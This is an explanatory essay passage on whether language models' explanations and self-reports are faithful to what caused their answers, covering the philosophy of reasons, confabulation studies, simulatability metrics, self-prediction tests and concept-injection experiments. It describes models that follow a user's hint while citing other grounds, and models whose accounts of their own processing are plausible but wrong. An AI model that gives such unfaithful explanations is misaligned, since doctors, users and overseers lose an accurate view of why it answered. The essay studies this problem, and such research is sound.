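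Nobody had asked these models to explain their answers, so a short answer that leaves out the hint isn't a false explanation. But a doctor would see only that answer in a chat window that hides the reasoning. If the software also deletes the reasoning before the doctor asks "Why reflux?", the model has to explain its diagnosis without the text that led to it.

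## What would make an answer to "why" correct?

The considerations that support an answer can differ from the causes that produced it. If a model is asked why it answered "reflux" and cites burning pain after meals, that symptom does support the answer, but it may not have caused the model to give it.

### Reasons and causes

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished causes from reasons in *Intention* (1957). If a face at the window makes someone jump and knock a cup off the table, they can say what caused it, but they had no reason for doing it. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask "why?" and expect a reason.

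When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers believed that reasons couldn't be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites a cause. Davidson's essay did the most to overturn that view.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson argues that we have many reasons for acting as we do, but act on only one of them. Suppose a man visits a rich aunt in hospital. He is fond of her and also hopes to inherit her money, but he may have gone only for the money. On Davidson's view, his hope of inheriting is then the real explanation because it caused him to go. Speaks's lecture notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (2004), add that such a reason always combines a favourable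 attitude with a belief. Here the man wants the money and believes that a visit will help him get it.

Whether a cause counts as the reason also depends on how it worked. In a later example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His wish caused the fall, but he didn't let go for that reason. A similar problem arises when the network answers "contradiction" because the word "asleep" appears. The sleeping man influenced its answer, but not through any understanding of what playing a guitar involves.

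For a language model, Davidson's condition means that a stated reason explains a diagnosis only if what it names helped produce the diagnosis. This applies even if the model has no beliefs or wants. The doctor's remark could be both a cause of the diagnosis and a good reason for it, since a doctor who has examined the patient may well be right. MYCIN openly counted a user's opinion as evidence. An explanation is faulty when it leaves out a remark that influenced the answer.

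### Sensible reasons that were not the causes

People make this mistake too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, the researchers expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight prompts doubled the frequency of the intended answer, from 10 to 20 per cent.

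The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could remember nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. When asked directly whether the word pairs could have affected them, about a third said they probably had, but these reports didn't match the actual effects. For some words, no students reported an influence, while for others, the number who did was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

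The experiment can't show that any particular student was wrong. At these rates, about half of those who gave an intended answer would have given it anyway, and some of them may really have thought of their mother's washing. The error is visible only across the group, because the word pairs led to many of the answers but students almost never mentioned them as a reason.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people judge what would plausibly have caused their response, rather than looking up what happened in their minds. They are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. In another of their studies, which supports this, students read a passage from a novel about a child's death, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read it thought it had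 increased the effect. Students who hadn't read it were shown it afterwards, and they predicted much the same effect as the readers had reported.

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text which causes people consider plausible, so it is well equipped to make the same kind of guess.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so this research doesn't show that people are usually wrong about themselves. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes, and then to say how they had chosen. When the researchers compared these reports with the pattern of choices, accuracy varied a good deal but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

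In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and nobody gave its position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the usual reading of this study. It argues that the study tests whether people know what caused their decision, and that introspection should be judged on whether they can observe the process of deciding. That may be a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the doctor, who is asking about the cause.

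### A model with good reasons that did not move it

Imagine a model that always gives the diagnosis the doctor suggests. If the doctor suggests nothing, it answers "reflux" when the pain follows meals and "angina" when it comes on with exercise. Given the familiar note, with burning pain after meals and "I suspect reflux", the model answers "reflux" and cites the pain as its reason.

The reply is medically sound, and the model would have reached the same diagnosis from the symptoms alone. But here the remark decided the answer. The symptoms, like the nephew's affection for his aunt, were a good reason but not the actual one.

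The doctor can still use the reply like a textbook, to check whether the symptoms fit. But the doctor can't treat it as a second opinion, because the model has only repeated the doctor's own and added medical support. If the next patient has angina and the doctor wrongly suspects reflux, this model will agree again.

A single test could easily miss the remark's influence. If the doctor deletes the remark, the model still answers "reflux", which suggests that the remark made no difference. Changing it to "I suspect angina" reveals the influence. A claim about what caused an answer implies how the model would respond to many changed versions of the input, so researchers can check it against several of them.

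### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave researchers two standard terms for judging explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge mistakes the explanation for the program's real reasoning when the defendant's liberty may depend on the decision.

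They also argue that nobody can assess an explanation's faithfulness by reading it and judging its quality. A person who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation, and anyone else can judge only whether it sounds right. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't rate an explanation lower because it supports a wrong answer. If the doctor's remark led the model to a wrong diagnosis, a faithful explanation has to include that bad reasoning.

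Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, than expect perfect faithfulness. Any explanation shorter than the process it describes leaves something out, so critics will always find an input on which it fails. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because persuasion serves the explainer's interests.

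*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on these methods, points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use various proxies for faithfulness, and the results can vary across tasks and models. The hint test is one proxy. Another measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

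### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. An observer reads the model's explanation of one answer, predicts its answers to changed versions of the question, and is scored on how many predictions are right. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, the observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has given the observer true information about the model, even though not all birds can fly.

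GPT-4 failed this test when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. An observer would then expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly isn't.

Chen and colleagues counted only the changed questions for which the explanation implied an answer:

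precision = correct predictions ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent on yes/no questions that needed several facts, where guessing would give about 50. Those models are long out of date, but a more lasting result is that precision had almost no relation to how plausible people found the explanations (a correlation of about 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more informative about the model.

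Precision has a weakness, which is that an observer might have predicted the answers just as well without the explanation. Later studies therefore measure the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This example uses the invented model that follows doctors' suggestions, and its figures are also invented. An observer sees the original note and the model's answer, "reflux", and predicts what the model will say about ten changed versions of the note. The observer then reads the model's explanation, "burning pain after meals", and predicts again.

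| Change to the note | Notes | Model's answer | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different age or sex | 4 | Reflux | 2 | 4 |
| No remark | 1 | Reflux | 1 | 1 |
| No remark, pain comes on with exercise | 3 | Angina | 2 | 3 |
| Remark kept, pain comes on with exercise | 1 | Reflux | 0 | 0 |
| Remark changed to "I suspect angina" | 1 | Angina | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 6 | 8 |

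The gain is 8/10 − 6/10, or 20 percentage points. The observer learned from the explanation that age and sex don't matter and that the timing of the pain sometimes does. But the explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one in the last case, because it didn't indicate that the model follows suggestions. Hase and Potts call an explanation "actively harmful" when it does this.

The score depends heavily on which notes the researchers choose. Without the last two notes, the explanation would have scored eight out of eight, even though it leaves out what decided the original answer.

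A diagnosis written out in full is harder to score than a one-word answer like "reflux" or "angina", because the observer can't be expected to predict the exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) instead identifies which pieces of information the explanation implies and checks whether the model's text contains them.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

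The best evidence on whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers is discouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 student volunteers saw yes/no questions with GPT-4's answers and predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and later with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

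Some of that confidence may have come from practice, since everyone did the version without explanations first. But we would also expect it if the explanations were more plausible than informative. The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One person noted that the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and was wrong.

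When language models made the predictions, the gains looked much larger, about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 30 for the older GPT-3.5. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one set of questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent after it read GPT-4's reasoning. It guessed on 92 per cent of the questions, up from 77, and 88 per cent of its guesses were right, up from 86. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, the gain would have been about 7 points.

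### Do they help other models?

Mayne and colleagues found more solid gains. They took 7,000 pairs of cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair usually differed in only one or two details, such as a patient's age. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the average accuracy of the five predicting models from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gain was between 4 and 11 percentage points.

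Part of this gain came because the explanation made the predictors less likely to predict a change that did not happen. When a changed detail made no difference to a model's answer, they predicted a different answer in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without the explanation and in 12 to 20 per cent with it. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points, against 11 or 12 for the others, because they predicted better to begin with.

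The results also varied by subject. Explanations gave 43 per cent of the possible improvement in predictions about diabetes but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made the predictions worse. Even a perfect explanation couldn't have scored 100 per cent, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For one Qwen model the highest possible score was 78 per cent, about twice what its explanations achieved.

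A second study by the Vienna researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared self-explanations with a simple form of inspection. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to 1,204 other questions about the same passages. Besides the models' own explanations, it could read a statement naming the sentence that had most influenced the answer. Software found that sentence by altering parts of the passage and checking for changes in the output.

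| What GPT-5 mini read | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before its answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence, found by software | 10 to 17 points |
| An explanation the model wrote after its answer | 3 to 4 points |

When a model has already answered, as in the doctor's case, asking it for an explanation was much less useful than finding the sentence from outside. Reasoning written before the answer may not have the same advantage on other tasks, since Hong and Roth's earlier study and the one by Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between it and explanations written afterward.

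Much of what made the reasoning useful also had little to do with the particular model. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This stopped GPT-5 mini from predicting a founding date for the Eastern one, but any careful reader could have pointed it out. When Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers, the gain was still 18 points, compared with 24 when they predicted the answers of the model that wrote it.

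Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. The substitutes gave 28 to 33 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

### Right predictions from a wrong account

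An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well and still misdescribe how the model works. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but Anthropic's researchers found two parallel paths and no sign of carrying. Anyone who believes Claude's account will correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, so the account would have very high precision. Its gain would be close to zero, since people can add without it, but neither score would show that the account conflicts with what the researchers found.

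Tests of this kind assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. Addition is a counterexample, because different methods give the same totals. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind a model's answer, but instead highlights random words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting doesn't show how the model decides.

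A wrong explanation is harder to detect when two features usually occur together. Suppose a model answers "reflux" whenever a note mentions antacids, but says it did so because of the burning pain after meals. Patients with that pain often take antacids, so the explanation will predict the model's answers to most real notes. It fails only on unusual notes, such as one about a patient who takes antacids but has pain during exercise.

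Researchers could write such notes themselves, but Mayne and colleagues prefer real cases because artificial changes can produce nonsense. When they tried one earlier method on breast cancer records, it created patients with medically inconsistent details. But related features tend to occur together in real cases, so these cases are less likely to expose an explanation that names the wrong feature.

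The measure can also give a true explanation a low score. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's internal settings would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it to predict anything.

Good predictions may be enough for the doctor, as long as the test included notes with different remarks. The mechanism matters more when a case is unlike any in the test, because two mechanisms that have always produced the same answers may then produce different ones. Until they do, we can't tell them apart by comparing outputs.

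## Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Suppose a doctor suggests reflux and a model agrees. The doctor then asks whether the remark influenced the diagnosis, the model says it did, and tests on changed notes confirm this. The model may still have answered without using any information about its own processing. A different chatbot could give the same correct answer from the transcript, because language models are known to agree with their users too readily.

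Accurate self-reports aren't enough to show that a model has access to its own states. The model must also describe itself more accurately than an outsider can, which is the privileged access that Li requires of an introspective model. Barez and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind this requirement, which is that a model's activations hold information about its computation, such as intermediate plans, and that the model can learn to put this information into words.

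Mayne and colleagues see signs that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. When they swapped explanations between models, a model's own explanations led to slightly better predictions of its behavior in every family, even when the replacements came from stronger models. Some of this could come from the chain of thought, which only the model itself can read, but the Gemma 3 models had the advantage too, and they don't write one. The outside models also had no examples of how the other model usually behaves, and a fairer test would give them such examples first.

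### Training both models on the same evidence

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran that fairer test. Researchers record how model A behaves on thousands of prompts, then train both A and another model, B, to predict A's behaviour from those records. They compare the two on new prompts:

advantage = accuracy of A's predictions about A − accuracy of B's predictions about A

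If A relied only on the records, B should predict A just as well, especially if B is the more capable model. If A does better, it has presumably used something the records don't contain. A might just be the better predictor in general, so the researchers also have both models predict B.

Binder and colleagues asked models about properties of the answers they would give, because a model asked for the answer itself could simply give it. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". They also asked whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, and whether it would pick the option that brings in more money. The models had to reply without a chain of thought. They were trained on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested on six others.

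| What the models predicted | Model predicting itself | Other model predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B gives way to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was the stronger model, but it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did. Its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The models' ability to predict themselves depended on training. Before it, they did little better than if they had always given the most common answer.

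Two further results are hard to explain by the training records alone. The records contained only each model's most likely answer, but the trained models could also estimate how likely their other answers were. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 and "bat" 10, it should predict a 70 per cent chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On such questions, training cut Llama's average error about itself from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o's error about Llama was still 21.3. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its answers had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, even without training on questions about the new behaviour.

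Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Some layers would compute "Fuji", and later ones would extract its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the main character's name in a story, since a single forward pass can't produce a whole review. They acknowledge that the ability has no practical use so far, because anyone who wants to know what a model would answer can run it.

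Llama's advantage over GPT-4o disappeared on the question closest to the doctor's, whether a user's hint or challenge would change a model's answer. Both models still beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Self-simulation may be harder here, because the model would have to work out its answer both with and without the user's influence.

Later versions of the test have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. But *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tested models without special training and found that they estimated the probabilities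 of their own answers better than other models did (p = 0.021). This advantage was easier to get because the other models had no training on the one they were predicting. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Tests on models trained to describe their own activations have given more positive results.

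### Self-access or similarity?

A model could also predict itself well because no other model is as similar to it. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so each may predict the other poorly even if neither has any access to its own states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore argue that a model's predictions about itself should be compared with those a nearly identical model makes about it.

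They tested this with grammar, where researchers can measure a model's preference without asking about it. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so for two sentences that differ by a word or so they computed

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If the replies draw on the model's own probabilities, they should match its direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

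The 21 models had between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and some differed only in the random seed used for training. Song, Mahowald and Hu analysed 294 sentence pairs on which the models didn't all agree. The correlation between a model's replies and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. The more alike two models were, the better one model's replies matched the other's preferences. A model's replies matched its own preferences no better than this trend predicted. The researchers got the same result when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text, including strings of random words with no right answer.

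These models had no training in predicting themselves, so the experiment doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also did badly before training. But it shows that beating one very different model is weak evidence of self-access. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to the abstractions each model has learned. On this reading, the results don't show that a model has any awareness of its own processing.

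### The dispute over temperature

Researchers also disagree about whether a model's report must be more accurate than an outsider's to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that the report be accurate and that the internal state it describes helped cause it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, and it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It could not have done so, and they concluded that it was imitating human writers.

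They did accept a second example, in which Gemini reported its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. If the network gives a token the score s, and T is the temperature, then

probability of the token ∝ e^(s/T)

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the software picks the first about 55 times as often as the second at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as often at 1.5. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At the high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the report, so these reports met both of Comșa and Shanahan's conditions.

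Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a report can be correct and caused by the state it describes without being introspection. For example, someone shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept could correctly say whether they had a fever, and their temperature would have caused the report. They propose a stricter condition, that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process available to a third party without special knowledge that uses the same amount of computation or less. This is more demanding than beating model B, since a simple classifier or a rule of thumb also counts as an outsider. They argue that if someone else can get the same information with no more computation, asking the model is in practice no different from using an external evaluator.

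The researchers repeated the temperature experiment with four GPT and Gemini models, but varied the request as well as the temperature. The models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a request for a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real temperature. When other models judged the same sentences, they did no worse than the model that had written them, and all the judgements were about as accurate as guessing.

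The first experiment shows that the reports followed the style of the text. The comparison is less informative, because if no model can do the task, the results reveal little about which one has better access. Temperature is also an unusual state to ask about, because the software applies it after the last layer. The network never receives the setting and can only infer it from the tokens picked. The influence of a doctor's remark, by contrast, arises inside the network.

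### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested whether models can report their activations. They ran a model such as Llama-3.1-8B on a sentence, averaged the activations at one layer over the sentence's tokens, and multiplied the result, h, by a chosen list of weights, v:

score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + …

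The researchers labelled each sentence 1 if its score was high and 0 if it was low. They then showed the model many labelled sentences, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label a new one.

The sentences described moral or immoral acts. One set of weights came from a probe trained to tell the two apart. The others were principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, which often have no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy improved as it saw more examples. It did best on the morality labels, and better on components that captured more of the variation. It still did far worse than someone with full knowledge of the activations could have. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their activations.

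The labels came from the activations, but the activations came from the sentence, so a model might predict the labels from the sentence alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They shuffled the morality labels before training the probe, so its weights no longer had anything to do with morality. A model that could read its activations might still learn the labels this probe produced, but the tested model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. For the principal components, they trained a classifier on the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before any layer processes them. With the same number of examples, the classifier did at least as well as the language model.

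Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that experiment, a prompt might claim that Rome is the capital of France, which conflicts with what the model has learned. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each belief was present across the model's layers, sorted the cases into three groups and asked the model to predict the group. The model was right in 42 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the belief. Singh and colleagues' classifiers saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and were right in 48 to 57 per cent. The comparison was unequal because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples, while the model had only 30 in its prompt. But it shows that the names alone hold enough information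 to reach such scores.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also altered the model's activations while leaving the text unchanged, and its predictions shifted accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that changing a representation will change anything the model computes from it, whether or not the model is monitoring that representation. Singh and colleagues' results show that these experiments can't establish that models have access to their activations, but don't prove that models lack it.

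In September 2026, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues tested whether models can control their activations, rather than report them, in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. In human neurofeedback, people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on a pattern of brain activity. Here, a model tried to raise a score over 50 turns, but had to repeat the same fixed sentence each time so that the text couldn't provide clues. The score came from a probe on the model's activations, for example one for positive sentiment, but the model didn't know this. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the probe's output or the model's own judgement of the sentence moved significantly in the rewarded direction. The effects were all small, and many came from a single model or dataset. Aoki and colleagues point out that success would have been evidence of privileged access, but failure doesn't rule it out.

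*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the next month, let models write their own sentences and found that outside models of similar skill could change the scores just as much. When the sentence was fixed, three of ten models changed the scores, by at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

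### Does a model have to represent its own states?

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. They also require the model's report to rest on a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another internal state. For example, a doctor who says "my diagnosis was a guess" is describing the process that produced the diagnosis, whereas "the patient has reflux" describes only the patient. Using activations can't be enough, because every layer of a transformer works on them, even when the model is doing something nobody would call introspection, such as classifying a film review as positive.

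They compare this to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. For instance, it can list its variables and check what kind of data each one holds. Transformers always use their activations, and the question is whether they also form descriptions of those activations that they can act on.

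Accurate reports can't settle that question. Suppose researchers tamper with a model's activations, as they do in concept injection, and this makes the numbers larger. A very simple rule could then detect the tampering:

if √(h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + …) > threshold, print "my activations were altered"

The rule uses information that a reader of the transcript lacks, and it could be highly reliable. But it reacts to a quantity, as the metal strip in a thermostat bends with heat, and doesn't need to represent the activations as states of the model. Self-simulation has a similar limitation. A model that works out "Fuji" and picks out the "u" has used its own processing, but its answer describes a word rather than the model itself.

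Singh and colleagues have no direct test for second-order representations, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they describe what would count as better evidence. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and later processing should use it, for example to express less confidence. Researchers should also check whether the state responds to abnormality or only to the size of the activations, by testing cases where the activations are large but nobody has tampered with them, and cases where tampering leaves their size unchanged.

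### The case for a functional definition

Comșa and Shanahan defend their weaker definition of introspection by noting that people may not meet a stronger one. On some theories, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish likewise define introspection by its function. On their definition, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour.

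Zakharova replies in *Missing the Subject* that this covers too much, because many complex systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. She also argues that someone who introspects can't be mistaken about whose state it is. A person who feels a pain can't wonder whether it is someone else's, but a model that judges its temperature from a sentence could equally be judging another model's. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge the related problem that any model can continue another model's conversation as if it had been its own.

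These objections matter much less for explaining a diagnosis than for treating introspection as evidence of a mind. Singh and colleagues object only to stronger interpretations of the results, and note that the researchers they criticise define introspection functionally. The doctor needs a reply that changes when the cause of the diagnosis changes, and a simple rule could provide that. The doctor also doesn't need the model to know more than every outsider, unless an available outsider could answer as well and with as little effort.

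On the functional view, researchers still need to test whether a model's report depends on what caused its answer or only on a cue that usually accompanies the cause. If a model reports that the remark influenced its diagnosis whenever the remark is strongly present in its activations, its reports will be accurate only as long as such remarks usually influence the diagnosis.

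## Can a model notice a state planted inside it?

When a model describes its own state correctly, it may have worked out the description from the text, as Singh and colleagues showed with classifiers that saw only the words. Concept injection avoids this problem because researchers change the model's activations but not the text. If they plant the concept of the ocean while a model reads an unrelated prompt, the prompt contains no sign of the change, so a model that detects it is using its activations.

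Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the test in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens it to neurosurgery. Other researchers have since repeated the test on many models and disagree about what the answers mean.

### How to plant a concept

Researchers first need the activation pattern for a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about oceans" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Lindsey then did the same with other randomly chosen words, averaged those recordings and subtracted the average:

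v = activations for "oceans" − average activations for other words

The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that each one asks for information. What remains, v, is a list of numbers that mostly reflects the ocean. In a new conversation, the researcher adds it to the residual stream at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's own list at a given token, h′ is the altered list, and α is the strength of the injection. Suppose the lists had only three numbers instead of thousands. If h is (4, 2, 6), v is (3, 0, −1) and α is 2, the later layers receive (10, 2, 4) and process these numbers as they would any others.

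Before the injection, the researcher tells the model that injecting "thoughts" into its network is possible and will happen in half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before this question and usually continues through the reply. In the other trials the researcher injects nothing, which shows how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

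Another model grades the replies. Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because an injection makes a model more likely to use the word, and the model could then infer the injection from what it wrote. This may have happened in one failed trial, where the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injection.

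Lindsey set four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The information must travel inside the network rather than through words the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before describing it.

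The last condition excludes true reports that a model makes without recognising anything about itself. If a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about, the model may start with the usual "I am thinking about" and the stimulation will supply "love". Asking whether there is an injected thought is a harder test, because a push towards "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey accepts that passing this test is only indirect evidence that a model meets the last condition, which resembles the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require.

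### One success in five

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, and the two newest, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one.

So a report from such a model means much more than a denial. Suppose a model reports 20 per cent of injections and never reports one falsely, and researchers inject something in half of the trials. Then

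chance of an injection after a "no" = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44 per cent

The model's denial has barely changed the odds.

Success also depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The model usually reported nothing if the injection was too weak, and the concept took over the reply if it was too strong. For example, with "dust" planted, the model described a faint speck of dust. At still higher strengths, models often produced garbled text. In some trials, the concept affected the reply even though the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

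To test whether an injection simply makes a model more inclined to answer "yes", Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also say "yes" because this lets it talk about the planted concept, so Lindsey changed the prompt to let a model that detected nothing talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

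Other variations suggest that the model was detecting something less specific than a concept. When Lindsey injected random lists of numbers, Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought, though only in 9 of 100 trials and only when the injection was much stronger. At a suitable strength, subtracting a concept's pattern worked about as well as adding it. In both experiments, the words the model claimed to notice, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern.

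Detection also depended on the prompt explaining what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. A doctor who asks "Why reflux?" gives the model no such explanation.

### A word the model did not choose

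Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model about an earlier answer. The model reads a sentence and has to give the first word that comes to mind, but the researcher writes the reply instead, for example "bread". The researcher then asks the model whether it meant to say that or said it by accident. Models typically reply that it was an accident.

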